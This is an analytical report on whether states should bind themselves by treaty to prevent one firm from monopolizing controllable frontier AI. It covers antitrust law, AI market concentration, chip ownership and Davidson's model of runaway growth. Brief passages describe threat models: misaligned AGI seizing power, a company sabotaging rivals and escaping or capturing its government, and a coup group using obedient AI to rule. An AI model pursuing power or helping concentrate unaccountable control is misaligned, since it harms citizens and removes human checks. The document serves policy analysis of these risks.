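# International rules against a single firm monopolizing controllable advanced AI

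## What is the worry about one firm and controllable AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions, analyse documents and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small group of companies, most of them American or Chinese, builds them, and nearly everyone else, including most governments, uses them as a customer. The worry is that this group could shrink to one firm, or to two or three, and that whoever remains could keep the lead permanently. States already have antitrust laws, but each wrote its own, mainly for its own market. The policy question is whether states should also bind one another by treaty to prevent such a monopoly or to limit what its owner may do with it.

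Some heads of AI companies share this unease. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, told an interviewer he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in the industry, which he said had happened "almost by accident".

### Whom the AI obeys

The worry about monopoly assumes that advanced AI is controllable, meaning that it reliably does what the people in charge of it want. The danger then lies in who those people are, whereas much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns systems that escape human control.

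The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) explain the worry in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms people in virtually all mental work, and they assume it could overpower humanity if it tried. An AGI with goals of its own may seize power, because power helps with almost any goal. An AGI that shares its operators' goals has no such motive, but it will pursue whatever they want, and they may want to dominate others. Deliberate misuse of this kind requires a fair degree of alignment, since nobody can carry out a plan with a machine that ignores instructions. A person or firm with a monopoly on aligned AGI could therefore hold power "far superior to that provided by any technology today", a phrase the paper takes from the philosopher Simon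 Friederich.

The conclusion depends heavily on the stipulation, and no AI in use today could overpower humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think the conflict may be avoidable, because some ways of aligning AI need not make misuse easier, though many current techniques plausibly do.

The phrase "designers or users" also leaves open whose wishes count when they conflict. A company trains the model, a customer rents it, and both may be in a country whose government can give the company orders. The company partly settles the matter when it trains the model and writes its terms of service, but its home state (the state where it is based, and whose government can most directly command it) may overrule the company. Whether the AI will obey is an engineering question, but whom it will obey depends largely on ownership and law.

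It is not settled whether anyone can build AI that obeys so reliably. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) judge that the alignment problem "still remains unsolved", and they quote company leaders who concede this. The assumption that AI can be controlled still matters for policy because it changes which rules look wise. Giving more people access to AI spreads power if the AI obeys, but may multiply the places where something can go wrong if it does not.

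### Three different harms

People who warn of an "AI monopoly" may mean any of three harms, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

The most familiar worry is that a firm without serious competitors can raise its prices, let its product get worse, or use its hold on one market to keep rivals out of another. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta* (2026), the European Commission, the European Union's executive and main competition authority, announced an order against such conduct. Meta owns WhatsApp, and in October 2025 it banned rival AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to connect to the service, which left its own assistant as the only one there. In March 2026 it let the rivals back in, but for a fee that the Commission thought had the same effect as the ban. In June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The order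 is provisional. The Commission has found an infringement only "at first sight" and is still investigating. The suspected dominance is also in messaging, not AI, so Meta could have done this even if it lagged well behind in AI.

AI could make the familiar harm of monopoly much larger. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, point out that a general-purpose model can serve as an input to almost any business, so its potential market may become the entire economy as the technology advances. While a steel monopolist can squeeze the buyers of steel, a firm that controlled the only good general-purpose AI could squeeze law firms, drug makers and software companies, and could also compete with them.

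Dependence is a separate worry, because a supplier that charges a fair price can still cut the customer off. *The AI power paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of AI companies, argues that most countries lack the money and knowledge to compete, so their access to frontier AI will depend on their relations with a handful of rich corporations and states. The programming tool Cursor depends on other companies' models in a similar way. After SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November 2026, as the contract allowed after a change of owner. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and cites earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies. European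 law would give a customer in Cursor's position little help, because the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider but not those whom a provider drops, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (The Next Web, 2026).

A country's hospitals or tax office could be in Cursor's position. The country would have no vote in the supplier's home state and perhaps no second supplier of equal quality. The supplier's government can also cut off access, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it barred foreign users from two Anthropic models. Still, dependence need not be ruinous. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves expect many countries to benefit from AI that they do not control, much as countries benefit from energy technology developed elsewhere.

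The gravest harm is political power in the hands of whoever directs the AI. Rulers have always needed other people, such as officials and soldiers, who can refuse, leak or resign. AI that does their work and reliably follows instructions would weaken that check. One of the 272 specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) imagined a mild version in which the three largest AI corporations amass a critical quantity of data and sell it to the government for surveillance. This would harm citizens, including those who are not customers, even if nobody was overcharged and no rival complained.

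Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, connect the economic and political worries when they discuss how concentration in the AI market could turn into an "unprecedented accumulation of power". However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentration alone does not establish that catastrophe will follow or that everyone else will permanently lose power. Anyone who predicts either outcome has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction, such as courts and elections, would fail. The paper also does not treat wide diffusion as the safe alternative, because someone would then have to monitor powerful capabilities in many more hands.

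### What competition law covers

Competition law, or antitrust, developed to deal with the first problem, overcharging and the exclusion of rivals. Its basic concept is market power, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) describes as the ability to keep prices profitably above the competitive level for a time, or to keep output, quality or innovation below it. Market power is a matter of degree, but under EU law a firm is either dominant in a given market at a given moment or it is not. A dominant firm is strong enough to act, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers.

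To decide whether a firm is dominant, an authority first defines the market by working out what customers could realistically use instead, then looks at market shares. Except in unusual circumstances, the Commission treats a share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance in itself. It considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%. In the United States, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal antitrust agencies, courts rarely find monopoly power below 50%, and the position must also be durable. Shares can overstate or understate a firm's power. The Commission gives them less weight where markets grow fast and products age quickly, as in AI, because the leader may soon change. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) takes up the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that high concentration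 may only mean that efficient firms have won customers. An authority therefore also examines barriers to entry, such as economies of scale, exclusive data and scarce talent, because a high share is a much stronger sign of lasting power when these barriers are high.

In both the European Union and the United States, a firm may legally win a whole market with a better product. But EU law prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position and gives it a "special responsibility" not to distort competition. The European Commission's factsheet *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2013) gives examples of possible abuse: selling at a loss to drive out rivals, refusing to supply an input that competitors cannot do without, and charging excessive prices. Fines can reach 10% of the firm's annual turnover. US law is narrower here and does not ban high prices as such.

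Competition law restricts how a firm behaves, but the people most afraid of an AI monopoly fear the power a firm would hold even if it behaved well. A company that built the best AI system, improved it faster than anyone else could follow, and treated its customers decently would break no antitrust rule, no matter how large its lead or how much power its directors held.

Two other branches of law affect how such a position could arise. Cartel law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. It covers a few AI firms acting as one, but it also raises some doubt about the legality of agreements that may be benign, such as a joint decision to slow down for safety. Merger control lets authorities review large acquisitions, usually before they take effect, and block them or attach conditions. It does little about a company that grows without buying others.

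When authorities find a breach, they can go beyond fines. The two strongest remedies are compulsory licensing, where the owner keeps a technology but must let rivals use it, and a break-up. The American telephone company AT&T went through both. It settled one antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to license its existing patents without charge, and another in 1984 by giving up its local telephone companies. These remedies would work differently on an AI developer. Telephone lines in Ohio and Texas can go to separate owners, but a trained model is a set of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy. Splitting the developer in two would either leave one half without the model or give both halves the model, which would amount to compulsory licensing. A break-up makes more sense between layers of the business, for example by separating the company that makes models from the one that rents out the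 computers.

### Binding rules and voluntary ones

All of this is the law of individual states or of the EU. A rule between states is binding if they have accepted it as an obligation under international law, most often in a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties records the principles that states must carry out in good faith the treaties they have joined, and that a treaty imposes no duties on a state that has not consented to it. Declarations, codes of conduct and company pledges are not legally binding, even when heads of government sign them, though a state that ignores one may suffer embarrassment.

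A binding treaty may still be poorly enforced. There is no world police force, and a state that breaks a treaty usually faces, at most, a tribunal, lost trade benefits or retaliation by the other parties. Such treaties also bind companies only indirectly, because the state takes on the duty and must then pass and apply its own laws to make its firms comply. Voluntary rules have advantages, since governments can agree on them in weeks and companies can sign them directly. In July 2023, seven AI developers, including one run by Suleyman, made safety pledges. Writing shortly afterward, Bremmer and Suleyman welcomed the pledges but called them "no substitute for legally binding national and international regulation". They also wanted AI companies to sign international agreements, which would be a marked departure from ordinary treaty practice.

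### When states should bind themselves

Treaties are slow to negotiate and hard to amend, so showing that an outcome would be bad is not enough to justify one. A reasonable test is that a binding international rule is justified if the harm crosses borders, the home state cannot or will not prevent it, and the rule would do better than the alternatives.

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis and colleagues, 2024) offers the published framework closest to this test. It notes that cooperation between states is complex and resource-intensive and that many AI issues do not need it. It then identifies four factors that give states a reason to act together: harms that cross borders, firms that escape strict rules by moving to lax places, governments with very unequal capacity to regulate, and a need for systems to work together across countries. The first factor matches the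 first part of the test, and the next two help explain why a home state may fail. The framework is about reasons to cooperate, but a state can have such a reason even when it would do better to handle an issue alone, so the test's third part is a comparison with alternatives.

The test gives a different result for each of the three harms. Overcharging crosses borders whenever a firm sells abroad, but the customers' own government can sometimes deal with it, as the Commission did with Meta, an American company. A treaty adds little unless such action fails. Dependence crosses borders by definition, and the firm's home state may be the source of the threat as well as the possible remedy. The alternatives are also more varied. A country can use several suppliers, run open-weight models (models whose trained parameters the developer has published) on its own computers, or build something jointly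 with its neighbours. Political power affects the home state's own citizens first. It becomes an international matter if the firm, or a government that commands the firm, can use the AI to coerce people elsewhere.

A government that can no longer control a leading AI company has good reason to want help from abroad, but one that profits from the company's lead has little reason to sign a treaty. The second government's signature matters most, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Supporters of binding rules therefore have to say what that government would get in return.

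People who agree on the test still disagree about when to act. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president, defended the Meta order by arguing that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". That argument is even stronger when a lead might become permanent. But early rules might target a monopolist that never appears, and meanwhile burden the smaller firms that might have prevented a monopoly. The weight each side deserves depends on how likely a lasting monopoly is.

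## Is frontier AI heading towards a single dominant firm?

The economic reasons to expect a lasting monopoly start with the cost of making a model. Korinek and Vipra analyzed these reasons in November 2024 for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. In their first draft, of September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival. By the revision, 16 developers had passed GPT-4's original version and competition was fierce. Korinek and Vipra did not predict a monopoly, but they doubted that this competition would last.

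### Why size pays

Frontier AI has economies of scale because training a model costs the same whether it ends up with a thousand customers or a billion. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million by one estimate, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. By then, computing costs for training frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Adapting a trained model to a particular use, such as reading medical records, is a much smaller fixed cost, and answering each additional request is cheap. If two firms spend the same on training, the one with ten times as many customers spends a tenth as much per customer, so it can undercut its rival or earn more at the same price.

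The same model can also check computer code, plan a holiday and edit an essay. A firm that already sells it to programmers pays only to adapt it for health care, while a newcomer building its own model for hospitals has to pay for all of the training. This second saving, an economy of scope, is why a few general-purpose models could end up in so many industries.

Newcomers also have trouble getting the inputs they need. Chips matter most because a model's performance improves predictably with the computing power ("compute") used to train it, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Developers can therefore estimate the gain before spending the money, which makes very large training runs easier to justify. Korinek and Vipra expected access to compute to remain a bottleneck for years.

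Good public text is running out, which favours companies that own search engines, email services or video sites. Publishers have also restricted access to their content. A 2024 study found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software, so a developer that starts now has less free material than the early ones had. Developers can make up some of the shortfall with synthetic data, which AI generates, but that uses more computing power and so favours firms that have the chips. Skilled researchers tend to go where the chips and other good researchers are, so a new firm has to pay them a premium to move.

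### How many firms can survive

An invented example shows how these costs limit the number of competitors. Suppose training a competitive model costs $10 billion, and over the life of one generation of models, customers pay $15 billion more than the models cost to run. A single firm earns $5 billion. If a second firm trains an equally good model and takes half the customers, each firm collects $7.5 billion and loses $2.5 billion. If the market grows until customers pay $30 billion above running costs, two firms earn $5 billion each, and three could break even.

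The table extends the example, with figures in billions of dollars. Its last two rows both start from the $30 billion market. In one, customers' payments double while training costs triple, and in the other, payments triple while training costs double.

| Paid above running costs | Training cost per firm | One firm earns | Two firms earn, each | Three firms earn, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 5 | −2.5 | −5 |
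| 30 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 | −10 |
| 90 | 20 | 70 | 25 | 10 |

Korinek and Vipra observe that training costs are rising, which reduces the number of firms that a market of a given size can support. They call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. But better models also enlarge the market, and they think it unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

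Every row of the table is a natural monopoly by the strict definition, because a second firm always duplicates the training. Yet two firms make money in two of the rows. The duplicated spending may be worth it to customers, because they get price competition and another supplier to turn to if one fails or drops them.

Losses also take time to drive firms out of the market. Once a firm has trained a model, it can't recover the training cost by closing, so it does better to keep selling at any price above running costs. It decides whether to quit when it has to pay for the next model, so a market can keep more firms than it can support for a whole model generation.

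The example leaves out a good deal. First, it ignores price competition, which can shrink the sum the two firms share and makes things worse for the second firm. If their models are interchangeable, each can take the other's customers by cutting its price slightly, until both charge little more than running costs and neither recovers its training costs. Observers in 2024 thought AI developers were close to this point. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months.

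Product differences relieve the pressure, because firms with different strengths can each charge their own customers more than running costs. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model had the best overall score on the index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, and set a record in mathematics, but it did not lead in software engineering.

Rich backers also matter, because a company can survive losses as long as someone covers them. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising revenue, and by late 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI came third on a popular chatbot ranking 17 months after he founded it, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Few people can spend that much, and the amount needed keeps rising. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the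 founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, Suleyman's company, under a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar deals with the smaller developers Adept and Character.ai. The growing cost of staying at the frontier seems to have been an important reason for these deals.

Imitation favors the follower over the leader. If the second firm in the $15 billion market can copy the first firm's advances and train an equally good model for $2 billion, it makes a profit of $5.5 billion, while the first firm still loses $2.5 billion. Cheap imitation therefore makes a monopoly hard to keep, though it may also discourage firms from paying for the next advance.

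### From a few firms to one

Many digital platform markets began with a first mover and went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses, until a shake-out left one platform or a few earning monopoly profits. Economists call this tipping. Investors accepted the losses because each hoped to own the survivor. The AI price cuts of 2024 are weak evidence that AI will stay competitive, since prices can also be very low in a market that is tipping.

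Korinek and Vipra list the factors that helped platform markets tip towards a single dominant firm. AI has the economies of scale and scope and the users who dislike switching, but it mostly lacks network effects, which arise when a service becomes more useful as other people join. Unlike a social network, a chatbot works just as well for you if nobody you know uses it.

User data is a more doubtful case. The developer of a popular model can use its conversations to improve it, which may attract more users and so produce more conversations. But such data is not the main source of improvement in AI models, and the economist Joshua Gans has shown that the loop does not guarantee dominance. If the value of extra data falls quickly enough, the loop can favour the firm that is behind. Suppose the first million conversations cut a model's error rate from 20% to 10%, and the second million only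 from 10% to 8%. A leader with one million conversations is ten points ahead of a rival with none. After each gathers another million, the gap is two points.

*Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a short account of Gans's research that he had an AI model write, separates three markets: the data a model learns from, the data it needs when it is used (such as a patient's records), and the answers sold to customers. A startup may do well in the first two and fail in the third, because an incumbent can keep its customers with a weaker AI if that AI is part of a platform they already depend on.

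Such a platform owner is vertically integrated, meaning that it controls more than one stage between the raw inputs and the customer. Vertical integration is the other main route to concentration in Korinek and Vipra's account. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its own models on them, and builds the models into Gmail and its office software. A company in that position could deny rivals chips or customers, or offer them worse terms. Integration can also lower prices, because one firm adds a single profit margin where two separate firms would each add their own. Korinek and Vipra also describe how AI could speed up its own development and so widen the leader's advantage, even if the leader had no customers.

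### How long a technical lead lasts

If one firm were coming to dominate through better models, its lead should be growing. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests of language models into one score. In July 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had led the index for about a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

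Those figures count models, however, so a company that replaces its own best model adds to the total. In the scores that Epoch AI published with the finding, the lead changes between companies much less often than between models. OpenAI had the top-scoring model for nearly all of the period from August 2025 to mid-June 2026, though Google's Gemini 3 Pro led from 18 November to 11 December 2025. Globaia, a site that presents Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since March 2023. That is still a lot of changes, but a company can keep the lead for far longer than the seven weeks a model does.

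OpenAI led for a long time, but not by much. In June 2026 its best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. In September the gap was two points, 166 to 164. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models by mid-November. The index mainly covers models that customers can use, so it would not show a lead that a company kept in-house.

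The gap between open-weight and closed models is another measure of how well followers keep up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its earlier estimate was three months, but the difference is too small to show much of a trend. The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly (September 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, although the best closed model at the time was well ahead of both.

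A four-month lead gives a firm little power to charge monopoly prices, because customers can switch to an open model that is about four months behind for little more than the cost of running it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

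Freely released models are a limited check on a dominant firm because their developers can stop releasing them at any time. They are also a weaker check in security than in commerce. A law firm loses little by using a model that is four months old, but for a government worried about cyberattacks, the latest seven months of progress may be what matters.

### Who has the chips and the revenue

Hardware is much more concentrated than test scores. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including chips China makes itself. China will not close that gap soon with its own production. Huawei, its main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

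Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. The Chinese figure is lower than the 10% above partly because it leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's computing power.

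Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI chips, which is a large share but well short of a monopoly, and it uses much of that for advertising, search and cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. If Google's 5 million H100 equivalents are a quarter of the world's stock, the total was about 20 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using roughly 1.7 million in the spring of 2026. A well-funded rival could rent existing chips instead of building all its own capacity, though it would have to outbid their current renters.

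The cost of competing in frontier AI is rising. The strongest sign is that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, though these totals are not the cost of training one model. But Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and one would not expect a challenger to outgrow the early leader, OpenAI, in a market that was tipping towards that leader.

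Revenue has likewise spread from one firm to two. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's technology accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI models, counting both its own sales (39%) and Microsoft's (30%), while Anthropic was too small to be listed separately. By August 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of more than $65 billion a year. Few other firms have reached a similar scale. Epoch AI estimated in *Leading AI companies* in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. This understates how much people use Chinese models, since several of the best are free, but free models don't bring in revenue to fund further training.

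The digital economy as a whole has quickly become more concentrated. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, reports in *Highly concentrated digital markets put consumers at risk* that the five largest digital multinationals raised their combined share of sales from 21% to 48% between 2017 and 2025, and their share of assets from 17% to 35%. These figures cover businesses such as online shopping and cloud computing as well as AI, so they are better evidence about the companies that back AI developers than about AI itself. They also describe five firms rather than one, and the five compete with each other in several of these markets.

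### Agents that are hard to leave

The evidence on quality is against the market tipping towards a single firm, but a market can tip for other reasons. Personal agents are AI systems that buy things, send emails and book tables for their users. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, an opinion article of November 2026, Max von Thun argues that developers want agents because the underlying models have become interchangeable for most tasks. An agent that knows its user's habits and has access to their bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly.

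Von Thun adds that the largest companies have a head start that has little to do with the quality of their AI. Google bundles its agent with Search and Android, Microsoft with Office, and Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram. He thinks the market could soon tip towards one firm or a few, and he wants governments to act now by requiring agents to work with rival services so that people can switch easily.

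This is a forecast, and he concedes that the market for agents is still competitive. His own list includes agents from six companies. Lock-in could also produce several closed platforms instead of one, with Microsoft dominant in the office and Google on the phone. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because platforms have used it to keep users who could have left. It could work even as the models themselves became cheaper and more alike, so a regulator who watched only the models would see healthy competition and miss the lock-in.

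### Few developers, fewer suppliers

Figures up to the end of 2026 show frontier AI concentrated in a few firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level on quality and take most of the revenue, Google has the most chips, and others with wealthy parent companies are close enough to catch up. Neither test scores nor revenue suggest that any one firm is pulling away. Training costs suggest that the group will stay small, and it could shrink further if investors lose patience before the market grows enough to cover every firm's training. A rule that applies only to a dominant firm might then apply to none of them, even though a handful of boards together controlled the technology.

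A firm can also have great power over AI without making the best model, if other developers depend on what it sells. In early 2024 Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for data centre graphics processors, the type of chip most developers train on. Its hold has since weakened. Google's own chips, which Broadcom supplies, do not count as graphics processors, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice as many as in the previous quarter. Nvidia therefore has a serious competitor, but Google, which designs the competing chips, is itself a leading AI developer.

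The cloud companies are in a similar position. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. Google is also an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing rival models, and they warned that it could use this position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI now has more suppliers, which makes that harder. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, which would let it own some of its capacity instead of renting it, but it would still rely on Google's designs.

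For a government outside the United States, the number of firms may matter less than where they are based. According to Epoch AI, every model that led its Capabilities Index from 2023 through at least the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. A health ministry in Brazil can seek competing bids from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but all three are subject to orders from the US government.

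## Could a firm grow beyond the reach of its home government?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google follow orders from Washington because the US government can fine them, take away their customers, seize their property and jail their managers. Powerful AI might change that in three ways. A firm might escape its government, so that officials could still give orders but no longer enforce them. It might capture the government, so that officials kept their powers but used them as the firm wished. Or the two might merge, with officials directing the firm's AI or the firm's managers running the state. People who warn about companies more powerful than countries often mix these up, although the evidence for each is quite different.

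### Growth that feeds on itself

The most detailed economic argument that a firm could outgrow its government's control was first made about countries. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether the country leading in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output. It might then hold what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, without attacking anyone. Davidson called the piece speculative and said he held its conclusions lightly.

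In recent history economies have grown at a roughly steady rate, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and would still be after a century of equal growth.

Davidson thinks AGI could break this pattern. He has in mind AI and robots that do physical as well as mental work. At present a country can invest in more factories, but it can't quickly produce more workers. After AGI it could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people. These would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots, so the growth rate would itself rise as the economy grew. He calls this superexponential growth and illustrates it with an equation:

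Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k sets how strongly size increases growth. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate equals k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, everyone else has a combined output of 40, and k is 0.001. After ten years the leader's denominator is 1 − (0.001 × 60 × 10), or 0.4, and its output is 60 / 0.4 = 150. The others' denominator is 0.6 and their output is about 67. The leader's share of total output has risen from 60% to 69%.

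| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Everyone else's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% | 7% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% | 10% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 150% | 11% |

The leader gains nine percentage points in the first ten years and another seven in the sixteenth year alone. Shortly before year 17, the denominator in the leader's equation reaches zero and the equation gives an infinite output. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation can describe growth only until energy, materials or the limits of technology slow it down.

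This scenario depends on extremely fast growth. Davidson estimates that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to pull so far ahead. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, k is close to zero and the leader's share stays at about 60%.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

The equation assumes that each country uses only its own resources. Countries trade, however, and Davidson accepts that the unit that matters is then the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If the countries producing the other 75% trade freely with each other, they form the larger economy and grow faster. Under the same equation, the American share falls to 10% after ten years. A leader therefore has to produce more than half of the world's output for its share to grow.

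Davidson finds it plausible that the United States would get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, its share would be 73%; the share itself can't grow eightfold from 25%. The comparison is generous because Britain started from a much smaller share, which left it far more room to grow. A bloc would get there more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

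No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML and production steps in several other countries. Davidson replies that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would still leave the leader with a majority of world output. A leader that could withstand such a break might then win terms of trade that let it keep pulling ahead, or it might gradually separate from the others.

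That answer assumes everyone loses the same proportion of output. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds and everyone else's by one-third, its share would drop from 60% to 43%, and the others would pull ahead. Countries that depend more on foreign suppliers lose more, and a country that had specialised in AI might well depend on them for nearly everything else.

Davidson himself is fairly convinced by the objection that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States during the decades they spent catching up. In AI, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model.

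Copying can keep the leader from pulling ahead, because it lets followers skip some of the research. Suppose that in the example above, this makes the followers 1.5 times as efficient as the leader at turning output into growth. Their k is then 0.0015, both sides initially grow at 6%, and the leader's share stays at exactly 60% however explosive growth becomes. If copying gives the followers a slightly larger advantage, they overtake the leader.

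A counter-argument is that people could not copy the leader's products fast enough. If the leader's AI produced new designs a hundred times faster than today's engineers, foreign engineers would still need months to take each product apart, and by then it would be obsolete. This argument applies to followers without comparable AI, but it is much weaker for those who can buy the leader's AI or use a rival's that is nearly as good.

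Davidson expects other countries to be able to buy help from American AI firms. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so these firms could earn enormous sums by telling, say, German factories how to build robots, which would then be on German soil. If several American firms competed for this business, the Germans might keep most of the gains, whereas a single firm could charge monopoly prices and take most of them itself. Competition among AI developers is thus one of the main reasons to expect the benefits to spread, and losing it would matter even to countries with no AI industry.

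To stop the spread, a government would have to ban sales that its own companies badly wanted to make. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort of this kind. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another version is a small group that seizes power in a coup and uses obedient AI to run both the government and the economy.

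He also considers whether the members of a winning bloc would trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A single country has less to fear, he argues, because its government could stop any part of it from breaking away. That argument is reasonable for a province, but for a firm it assumes the point in question, that the government will still be stronger than everyone inside its borders.

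Wealth is also a poor measure of power between states with nuclear weapons. The American economy is many times larger than Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Moscow. Davidson deliberately left out military matters, so his model shows at most how a country or firm might get rich enough to try to dictate to others.

### From a country to a company

In an appendix, Davidson judges it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a company could grow beyond the reach of its home government. He says the company would have to go through two stages.

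In the first stage, the company gains a monopoly on frontier AI. It is the first to automate AI research, and the rapid progress that follows puts it ahead. It then protects its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, which it can afford because its better products attract more investment or because it makes better use of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. It fights antitrust cases in court and encourages the government to rely on its services, so that officials hesitate to disrupt it. For months or years, it controls nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality.

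In the second stage, the company turns its cognitive work into physical capital, such as machines, factories and power stations. It needs more than half of the world's total before a rival catches up in AI. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so even spending $1 trillion a year would not buy enough, and the company has to build machines that build more machines. Davidson generously supposes that it has acquired $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months left. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, which is more than everyone else has.

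He would bet against monthly doubling straight after AGI, and estimates that doubling would take about a year at that point. At that speed the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half of one per cent of the world's capital. It would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing. He is less sceptical in a later note, which considers growth after AI has rapidly improved its own software. The AI would be far better by then and might design machines that copy themselves much faster.

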